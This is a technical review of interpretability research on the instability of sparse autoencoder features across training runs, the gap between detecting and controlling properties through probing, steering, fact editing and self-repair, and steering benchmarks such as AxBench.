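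Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. It also occurred on artificial data with four known features, where the SAE had room for exactly four. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it merged the two as described above. An SAE can therefore miss true features even when it has room for all of them.

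Splitting and absorption can both occur without a change of seed, but they increase the number of dictionaries that score about equally well. When a dictionary has room for only some of the possible combinations, different runs may well learn different ones. Some absorbed features could still be perfectly stable, because the penalty pushes every run towards the same merger.

### Concepts without preferred axes

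The next cause lies in the shape of the representation. Suppose one run's features are the four axes of a four-dimensional space, and another run's features are the rows of

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so they are the axes after a rotation. Every cosine similarity between a row and an axis is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature passes the usual threshold of 0.7 and the two dictionaries share 0% of their features. Yet both dictionaries span the same space, and either can rebuild any activation in it exactly if strengths can be negative.

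Sparsity can still determine which of the two dictionaries is learned if the activations need fewer features from one of them on average. For example, the activation (2, 0, 0, 0) needs one feature from the first dictionary and all four from the second. But if the activations are spread evenly in every direction, neither dictionary is sparser on average, and the result depends on the initial values.

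Some concepts in language models seem to lack preferred axes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found smooth, curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week, with the days forming a circle. When they gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the arrangement affects behaviour.

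Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point on a circle with non-negative strengths, and they still can after being rotated by any angle. If a second run's directions are rotated 60 degrees from the first run's, each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the two nearest directions from the first run, so none match. An SAE can also *tile* the circle with features that each respond to one arc, and the arcs may start and end in different places in each run. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two solutions, spreading a concept over many partly redundant features. On their account, two runs can both be valid even if none of their features match.

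### Changes in the model itself

The comparisons so far have kept the language model fixed. Fine-tuning or further training changes the model's activations, so a new dictionary should differ from the old one if the model has learned something. In the *Circuit-Diff* experiment described earlier, editing a single fact was enough to make an existing cross-layer transcoder (CLT) rely much more on error terms for prompts about that fact.

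Telling such changes apart from seed noise requires a control. If two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model share 42% of their features, a 40% overlap between SAEs trained before and after fine-tuning is almost no evidence of what fine-tuning did. Starting the second SAE from the weights of the first would raise the overlap, but some of it would then come from the shared starting weights.

### What 96 runs on one model have in common

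The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 all used activations from layer 7, with 16,384 features each and 64 active per token. They received the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting numbers differed. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, the *reappearance probability* is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs containing a feature with cosine similarity} \geq 0.7}{95}.$$

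A feature found again in 57 of the other 95 runs scores 0.6. The researchers call a feature stable if it scores at least 0.95 and unstable if it scores at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Several features could match the same counterpart, but strict one-to-one matching gave almost the same matches.

Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. This ratio of about 2.4 to one is smaller than the four-to-one ratio in the masking test described earlier, so rarity alone does not explain why removing unstable features did less harm than removing stable ones.

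The unstable features of different SAEs occupied much the same region of activation space, even though the individual features did not reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues computed the directions that best summarise one SAE's unstable features and found that these captured another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as directions computed from that second SAE itself. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their decoder vectors worked almost equally well on other SAEs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of its guesses that are right, was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature as unstable.

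But this shared region is large. Its effective dimension is about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. A random subspace of 500 dimensions would capture about 65% of the squared length of an unrelated vector, so some of the agreement is expected by chance. The classifier is better evidence that the region is distinctive.

An experiment on artificial data shows that a region can be reproducible even when its features are not. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the part of the dictionary that covered the plane was more similar between runs than expected by chance. The spark condition predicts this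 difficulty, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that it produces all the unstable features in GPT-2. Many of those respond to word fragments such as "Tro", and text may contain more fragments than the dictionary has room for, so each run learns a different subset. This explanation would fit the drop in unstable features in layer 4 of GPT-2 when the dictionary grew fourfold, but not the sharp rise in one layer of Pythia.

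### Remedies and how well they have worked

Each remedy narrows the range of dictionaries that training can settle on, or picks the better features after training. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduces *archetypal* dictionaries, in which every feature must be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. Wang and colleagues train an SAE to reconstruct activations as well as possible from the first features in its list, wherever the list is cut off, which gives each feature a definite rank. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights.

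Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the features of several SAEs, discard near-duplicates, keep those most likely to reappear and briefly train the result. The identifiable SAEs of Nelson and colleagues, published in May 2026, allow features to have negative strengths, so that one feature can cover two opposite directions, and penalise dependence between features that are active together. One version also computes the strengths in several steps instead of one.

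| Remedy | Gain in stability | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypal dictionaries | Higher reported scores than top-k SAEs, which scored about 0.5; no advantage from random starts | Features must stay near averages of the data | Vision models; Pythia 160M |
| Ordered features | Similarity to the true features of 0.81 instead of 0.48 on artificial data; on Gemma 2, only high-ranked features improved | Slightly worse reconstruction on Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M |
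| Weight penalty | Shared features rose from under 2% to about 35% of live ones | About 90% of features died | Pythia 70M, 16,384 features |
| Pooling across seeds | Far fewer unstable features | Training several SAEs instead of one | GPT-2, 16,384 features |
| Identifiable SAEs, one-step version | Average similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.86 on Pythia | Slightly worse reconstruction | Pythia 160M and a vision model, 4,096 features |

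The archetypal result has the most serious problem. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that the method takes its starting features from a clustering procedure that returns the same cluster centres every time. Both runs therefore begin with identical decoder vectors, which may explain why they agree at the end. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end, from *stabilization*, in which runs with different starting points converge on the same solution. Only stabilization shows that the data determines the features.

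When archetypal SAEs for Pythia 160M started from random points, the runs converged at about half the rate of ordinary top-k SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from a feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.35, against 0.17 for the ordinary SAEs. This measure is flawed when all activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, because their cluster centres then look similar whatever they represent. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average similarity between different centres for Pythia from 0.362 to 0.002. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

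The weight penalty's gain looks smaller in absolute numbers. It left 1,699 live features in the SAE used for further tests, and 35% of those is about 600 shared features. The unpenalised SAE had 16,384 live features, of which fewer than 2%, or about 330, were shared. This baseline of under 2% is also surprisingly low compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia 160M with a similar definition. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn mostly the same features, but they did not test this. Among features with a valid label, the penalty did roughly double the share of successful steering attempts, from 6.3% to 13.0%.

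Ordered and identifiable SAEs both do much better on artificial data than on language models. On artificial data with 4,096 true features, the full version of the identifiable SAE raised the average similarity between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. On Pythia, the same version scored 0.80, slightly below the ordinary SAE. Allowing negative strengths and changing nothing else gave the best score, 0.87, and raised the overlap between the features active on the same token from 40% to 63%. Ordered SAEs for Gemma 2 were more stable than a related design with nested groups of features, but only for roughly the first 1,000 to 2,000 of their 4,096 features. Averaged over the whole dictionary, they were less stable.

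Part of the explanation may be that artificial data is built from a fixed list of separate directions, as the theory assumes, whereas a language model's activations may not be. Nelson and colleagues themselves suspect the training process, because the full version reconstructs Pythia's activations better than any other version.

Pooling has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. The pooled SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, and its labels scored slightly higher (0.85 against 0.82), but it did a little worse on two tests of removing specific information. Pooling does not make training itself more consistent. During the brief final training, some features drifted back towards directions that seldom reappear across training runs, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. Selecting the most reproducible features also tends to discard rare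 ones.

Any new design should at least beat the much simpler option of changing an ordinary SAE's settings. In GPT-2, reducing the active features per token from 80 to 32 cut the share of unstable features from 11.8% to 5.3%, but explained variance also fell from 90% to 86%.

Researchers can also change the language model itself. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes a model together with its SAE while keeping the feature directions close to perpendicular. Each activation then has only one description in terms of the features. As with Steerling, this gives a clearer account of the modified model but less information about the original.

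No language model in the table is larger than Gemma 2 2B, and no dictionary has more than 16,384 features. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and it is unknown whether any of these remedies would work at that size.

### Whether unstable features can be the model's own units

One could naturally argue that unstable features cannot be real. The language model is the same in every run, so whatever units it computes with are also the same. By this argument, a feature that disappears when only the SAE's initial weights change must have come from the SAE.

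The last step assumes that each run finds all of the model's units, but SAEs don't. Suppose the model's later layers read the four axes in the rotation example separately. Then the first run has found the model's units and the second has not, but a comparison between them would count all eight features as unmatched. So when features are unstable, agreement between runs can't identify the real units, though one of the runs may still have found them. Stability can also mislead, because a feature that fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover, like the one for "starts with S", could appear in every run.

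Nelson and colleagues take a realist view, arguing that if the model has one true mechanism and two SAEs suggest different ones, the SAEs cannot both be correct. On this view, disagreement between runs is measurement error, and better methods should reduce it. Many features reappear in nearly every run, which supports this view, especially since far fewer do so when the language model has random weights. But longer training does not remove the instability, and the features also change with dictionary size, which has no correct value. A realist can reply that the model has definite units and SAEs are poor at finding them, but if so, there is little reason to trust the features an SAE does find.

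Barez and colleagues recommend treating SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique, complete and indivisible set of units exists, and suggest trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. Both recommendations are sensible for exploring a model or building a classifier, where a decomposition only has to be useful.

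Two decompositions that describe the same activation equally well can imply different interventions, which is a problem when researchers want to change the model. For example, removing the first axis feature from the activation (3, 1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0, 0). In a rotated dictionary with the feature (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), that feature has strength 2, and removing it leaves (2, 0, −1, −1). The later layers therefore receive different vectors, and at most one of these edits is likely to remove a single property cleanly. Researchers would need to test the edits on the model to find out which, because reconstruction error and agreement between runs cannot show this.

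Bhalla and colleagues reject the assumption that the units are single directions. If the model represents the days of the week as a circle, the unit is the circle or the plane that contains it, and the choice of axes within the plane is arbitrary. This would explain why features differ between runs while the space they span stays the same. It would also explain why steering with one feature is often unreliable, since adding a single direction can push the activation off the circle instead of along it.

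Deciding which subspace counts as a unit is difficult. The whole activation space is perfectly reproducible, but identifying it explains nothing. Researchers can find the plane for weekdays because they already know what weekdays are and can write prompts about them. To find unfamiliar concepts, Bhalla and colleagues group SAE features that tend to occur together or to exclude one another. The method recovered the known shapes in artificial data and some familiar ones in real models, but they consider it unreliable because many features respond to several parts of a shape or to more than one shape.

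The case for subspaces is therefore strongest for concepts like the weekdays, where the space is small and moving through it changes the model's output predictably. It is much weaker for the unstable features in GPT-2. Their shared region takes up more than half of the dimensions, and nobody has yet divided it into smaller parts with known effects on what the model does.

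## Why detecting a property is different from controlling it

A barometer's needle predicts the weather because air pressure moves the needle and also affects the weather. Pushing the needle round to "rain" by hand does not make it rain. A direction in a model's activations can be like the needle, tracking a property closely while contributing almost nothing to what the model does about it. Researchers who find such a direction may be making any of three claims:

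| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The property is *decodable* from the activations | A probe predicts it on inputs outside the probe's training data |
| The model *uses* the information | Removing or swapping the information changes what the model does |
| The direction gives *control* | Changing it changes behaviour as intended, with little other damage |

A model can use information that researchers cannot easily change, and altering its internal values can affect a behaviour in which those values normally play no part.

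### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model declines to answer whenever its refusal score is above 1, and the score is

$$\text{refusal} = 0.1\,k + 2\,r.$$

The knowledge signal $k$ is 1 if the question is about something invented and −1 if it is about something real. The refusal signal $r$ varies from question to question. A probe that reads $k$ separates the two kinds of question perfectly.

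If $k = 1$ and $r = 0.2$, the score is 0.5 and the model makes up an answer. Adding 3 to $k$ raises the score by only 0.3, so the model still answers. Adding 3 to $r$ raises it by 6, and the model refuses. To get the same effect through $k$, a researcher would have to add 60 to a number that normally never exceeds 1. The probe's accuracy depends on how cleanly $k$ differs between the two kinds of question, but the effect of steering $k$ depends on its coefficient, 0.1.

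Moving activations along a direction that detects a property well can even have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose $r$ averages 1 lower for invented things than for real ones. The difference between the average activations is then $(2, -1)$, and this direction can still separate the two kinds of question. But moving 3 units along it adds about 2.7 to $k$ and subtracts about 1.3 from $r$, so the refusal score falls by 2.4.

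### Correcting missed medical emergencies

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information inside a model could help to correct its mistakes. It used 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of these hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%.

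Basu and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards the model caught, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful. The keyword search used to count detections also missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the model's detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%.

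Part of the probe's score may reflect who wrote the cases. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished these two sources would reach an AUROC of about 83%. Probes also scored 96% at the earliest layer, so much of the information may come directly from the wording.

Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of making a model catch more hazards. One used Steerling-8B, the model with named concepts, and the others used Qwen. These are the results at the best setting for each:

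| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting named concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Setting SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Steering with a "truthfulness separator vector" | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Setting named concepts seems to have worked by disturbing the model generally. Switching off random concepts corrected more cases (26) than switching off hazard concepts, as shown in the table, but it also made more correct cases wrong (29). More than 99.9% of the model's concept activations were below 0.01, so the concepts had little influence to begin with.

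The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on only 62,662 activations, all from the same 400 cases, whereas the SAEs in earlier sections were trained on millions or billions. About 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, so it was hardly sparse, and changing 20 of them may have been too small an intervention to matter. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but without measurements of those layers, nobody can tell whether that happened or the change was too weak.

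The last two methods both add, at neighbouring layers, the average difference between Qwen's activations on hazards it caught and on hazards it missed. At a strength of 1, each lost as many detections as it gained, much like a random direction. At a strength of 5, the separator vector gained 10 detections overall, while a random direction lost 6. The vector therefore seems to affect the decision, but even at a strength of 10 it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The counts also cover only hazardous cases, so a change that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would look like a success.

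The separator vector also differed from the probe's direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction from harmless to hazardous cases was 0.50. Several plausible corrections failed on most errors, but the experiment did not test the effect of pushing along the direction that best detects hazards.

### Output format and invented names

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for two behaviours of Gemma 2 2B. In one, the model always wrapped its answer in code-block markup when asked for JSON, a format for structured data. The researchers subtracted the vector that promotes the code-block marker from the one that promotes an opening brace. Adding the result at layers 20 to 25 removed the markup on every query, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. The same direction also distinguished wrapped answers from clean ones,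 so it provided both detection and control.

The other behaviour was making up answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", which the model did about 70% of the time. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could tell invented things from real ones with an AUC of 1.000. The researchers built a detection direction by subtracting words that open confident answers, such as "The", from words that open cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". They built a refusal direction in the same way, subtracting words such as "Yes" from words such as "cannot". The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees.

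Steering with this detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, so it gave some control. Another detection direction, the difference between average activations on invented and real things, separated the two perfectly, but adding it made refusals less common. This is the same kind of failure as in the example with two numbers.

Removing the detection direction from the activations hardly changed the model's next-token prediction for Norlandia. This suggests the model made little use of that direction, but other directions carrying the same information remained.

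Galeone and colleagues got better results by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On harder questions, this raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The exact angle may not matter much. In a trial with 20 invented things, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates between 80% and 90%, compared with 60% without steering.

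Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detection and steering directions does not predict which behaviours researchers can steer. For format, a detection direction computed from activations was also nearly perpendicular to the steering direction, yet steering worked every time. The two had appeared aligned because the same vector was used for both detection and steering. The angle did not determine behaviour across models, either. Llama 3.2 1B had an angle similar to Gemma's but refused every question about an invented thing.

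There is also no single detection direction from which to measure the angle, since the two detection directions for invented things had a cosine similarity of only 0.11. Suppose a model stores two copies of $k$ and only one affects refusal. A probe can read either copy perfectly, so its accuracy doesn't show which one affects refusal.

Galeone and colleagues still regard the small positive cosine as a signature of the gap, because it was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they tested. But their word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on the positive side of one and the negative side of the other. If the vectors for all the listed words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of about 0.11.

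A more useful difference between the two behaviours was how well the steering direction also detected the property. The format direction detected it almost perfectly, while the refusal direction detected invented things with an AUC of only about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule, and steering benchmarks cover many more.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Researchers face a similar problem when they change a model's weights instead of its activations. Early methods for editing facts used *causal tracing* to help choose which layers to edit. For example, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% when prompted for the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. Researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability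 of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carry the fact.

In GPT-J, tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether editing that layer would change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts using ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

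Part of the reason is that ROME almost always worked. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance in editing success.

They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Causal tracing finds where the model carries a fact, which is not necessarily where an edit will change the answer.

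Later work shows that location can still matter. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation between tracing results and the best layers to edit was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

An edit may change the answer to one prompt while leaving the old fact elsewhere in the model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether their edits held when they asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on some of the original facts. Choosing which components to edit by their effect on the output often did no better than updating the whole model. Edits were more robust when they targeted the MLPs that look up the fact and add it to the residual stream. For facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues found these MLPs by looking for the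 layers where a probe's accuracy rose sharply, so decodability helped to locate a step in the computation.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people. They let training on each group of profiles change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the details were stored. Current methods for removing knowledge appeared to work when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could recover the details. A simple method restricted to the right weights removed the details well and resisted those attacks. Knowing the location can therefore help a great deal, at least when training has confined the information to one set of weights, which ordinary training does not do.

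### How other components compensate

Even a component that the model uses may seem unimportant when researchers remove it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual sentences. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss in the top token's logit.

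Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is 0.3. The compensation varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from rescaling. A model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which increases the effect of the remaining components on the logits.

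When a model compensates for a removed component, the compensation may come from something the intact model already does. Suppose a later neuron always subtracts 60% of what a head adds to a logit. If the head adds 0.5, the neuron subtracts 0.3, leaving a net increase of 0.2. Removing the head also eliminates the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5, although the neuron follows the same rule as before.

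Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what researchers call self-repair works like this. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how the contribution $E$ of each later component changed:

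$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\,\lambda.$$

When $\lambda = 1$, the signal has its normal value. At −1 it has its value for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. A component with $\text{own} = 0.1$ and $\gamma = -0.4$ contributes −0.3 normally, 0.1 at the midpoint and 0.5 when the signal is reversed, so it changes from opposing the verdict to supporting it under the same rule.

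Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these counteracted the signal. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values reasonably well. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and the researchers selected components whose output vocabulary was related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

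The formula also shows why setting a neuron to zero may do more than remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -4$, far beyond the false statement's $\lambda = -1$. The ablation therefore pushes the model strongly towards judging the statement false.

Compensation complicates control because later components can cancel part of an intended change. If this opposition exists before the intervention, researchers may be able to anticipate it. Ahmad and colleagues found that the strength of the coupling had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a measure calculated from the model's weights alone.

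### Why successful steering does not prove that the model represents the concept

The opposite mistake is to infer from successful steering that the model itself works that way. Add a third number to the earlier example:

$$\text{refusal} = 0.1\,k + 2\,r + 5\,s.$$

Suppose $s$ is zero on every ordinary input, but adding 3 to it raises the refusal score by 15, making it the best way to steer the model. Even so, $s$ does not affect whether the model normally refuses.

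*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering vector as a control handle, meaning a way to change a model's behaviour. Even if adding a vector reliably makes a model more honest, this does not show that the vector is the model's representation of honesty. The vector may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut, and other vectors might work just as well.

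*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) revisits earlier work that used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and steered those heads to make its answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, the selected heads worked much better than random ones. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for a given set of heads, 16 random heads were often as effective as the selected ones, and nearly as effective as training the output weights of all the attention layers. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads worked as well on their own, although a probe could not read truthfulness accurately from any of them.

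A trained edit probably brings its own information into the model, so its success is little evidence that a head already contained that information. The selected heads also did better under simple steering, but this is not decisive, because the researchers used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the steering vectors.

Joshi and colleagues use the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims to evidence. For refusal, its three levels are:

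| Level | Question | What a positive answer does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | That this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | That this is the model's own mechanism, or that it works on new kinds of prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would changing them have made the model refuse one particular harmful prompt that it answered? | That the same change works on other prompts |

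Probing can show that a property is associated with a model's activations, but researchers have to intervene on the model, for example by steering or ablation, to test whether those activations affect its behavior. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the result may reflect the field's vocabulary more than the reliability of its findings.

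A researcher can test a counterfactual in a neural network by running the same prompt again with one activation changed. This shows the effect of that specific change, but it doesn't establish that the activation represents a property such as refusal, or which other parts of the model should stay fixed during the test. Freezing later layers can give a different answer from letting them respond, as the work on compensation shows.

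To support the claim that a steering vector corresponds to a concept the model uses, Joshi and colleagues recommend checking that the vector works on different kinds of input and that its effects are specific to the concept. Ideally, changes to the vector should also combine with the rest of the model's computation as the explanation predicts. The direction $s$ might pass the first two checks, but an interchange intervention would show that the model doesn't use it on ordinary inputs. Because $s$ is zero on all of them, swapping its value between two prompts would change nothing.

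## Which features change behaviour when they are adjusted

An SAE offers thousands of directions for steering a model, and most public SAEs come with a label for each feature. These labels usually describe the passages on which a feature is most active, so a label is a claim about what the feature detects. It can be a poor guide to how the model's behaviour changes when someone turns the feature up or down.

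### What steering adds to an activation

The simplest way to steer is to add the feature's decoder vector $v_f$ to the residual stream at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_f .$$

Another common method, *clamping*, fixes the feature's strength at $\alpha$ on every token, whatever strength $z_f$ the encoder computed there. If the rest of the activation stays the same, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, this comes to

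$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, v_f .$$

With $\alpha = 10$, a token where the feature already has strength 3 receives 7 units of the vector, and a token where the feature is inactive receives 10.

Both methods change more than one property, because feature directions overlap. If another feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $v_f$, adding 20 units of $v_f$ also moves the activation 6 units along that other direction. A small adjustment may have no visible effect, but a large one disturbs many other features and can produce activations unlike any the model normally computes.

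The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with a feature labelled as the effects of coffee on health. The unsteered model continued the prompt "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With steering at strength 5, the model wrote about coffee. At 6 it first named hot tea, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. Other features had no visible effect below strength 10.

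Anthropic found that steering a model at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to its benchmark scores. Ronge and colleagues point out that features with hardly any effect would also pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that adjusting a feature changes the model's behaviour.

### Input features and output features

Some features mainly respond to a concept in the text, while others mainly make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call these input features and output features, and score each feature for both roles. They start with the *logit lens*, which multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the matrix that turns final activations into logits. They use the result to find the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if it acted on the output directly.

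The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly. They take the token from the list that now ranks highest, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p .$$

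The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability in this formula. The score is therefore close to the probability that steering adds to the best token on the list.

In Gemma 2, a layer-8 feature for the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The intervention seems to have changed the model's representation of its input rather than making it output "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, while stronger steering produced only the word "hair" repeatedly.

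Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. Few features scored highly on both. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in each steered text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding the same number at random did not help. This test is partly circular because the score and the outcome are both based on tokens from the same list, so a benchmark with an outside judge is a better check.

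### AxBench

The usual benchmark for steering is AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built around short descriptions of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A steered model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model judges the result, giving 0, 1 or 2 each for the presence of the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

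$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F} .$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, but scores of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, so a method that ignores the instruction cannot make up for it by constantly mentioning the concept.

The main test used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For every concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five instructions and measured the score on five others. They also tested how well each method detects the concept in text. These are averages over the two models:

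| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
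| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting the model with an instruction to include the concept, written by another language model, beat every method that changes activations. Steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept, which takes almost no training, also beat SAEs, though only on about 59% of concepts. Some other baselines did worse than SAEs. Choosing the SAE feature that best detects a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

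With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. In earlier layers, steering past a certain strength also lowered the concept score, which measures how well the steering inserted the concept.

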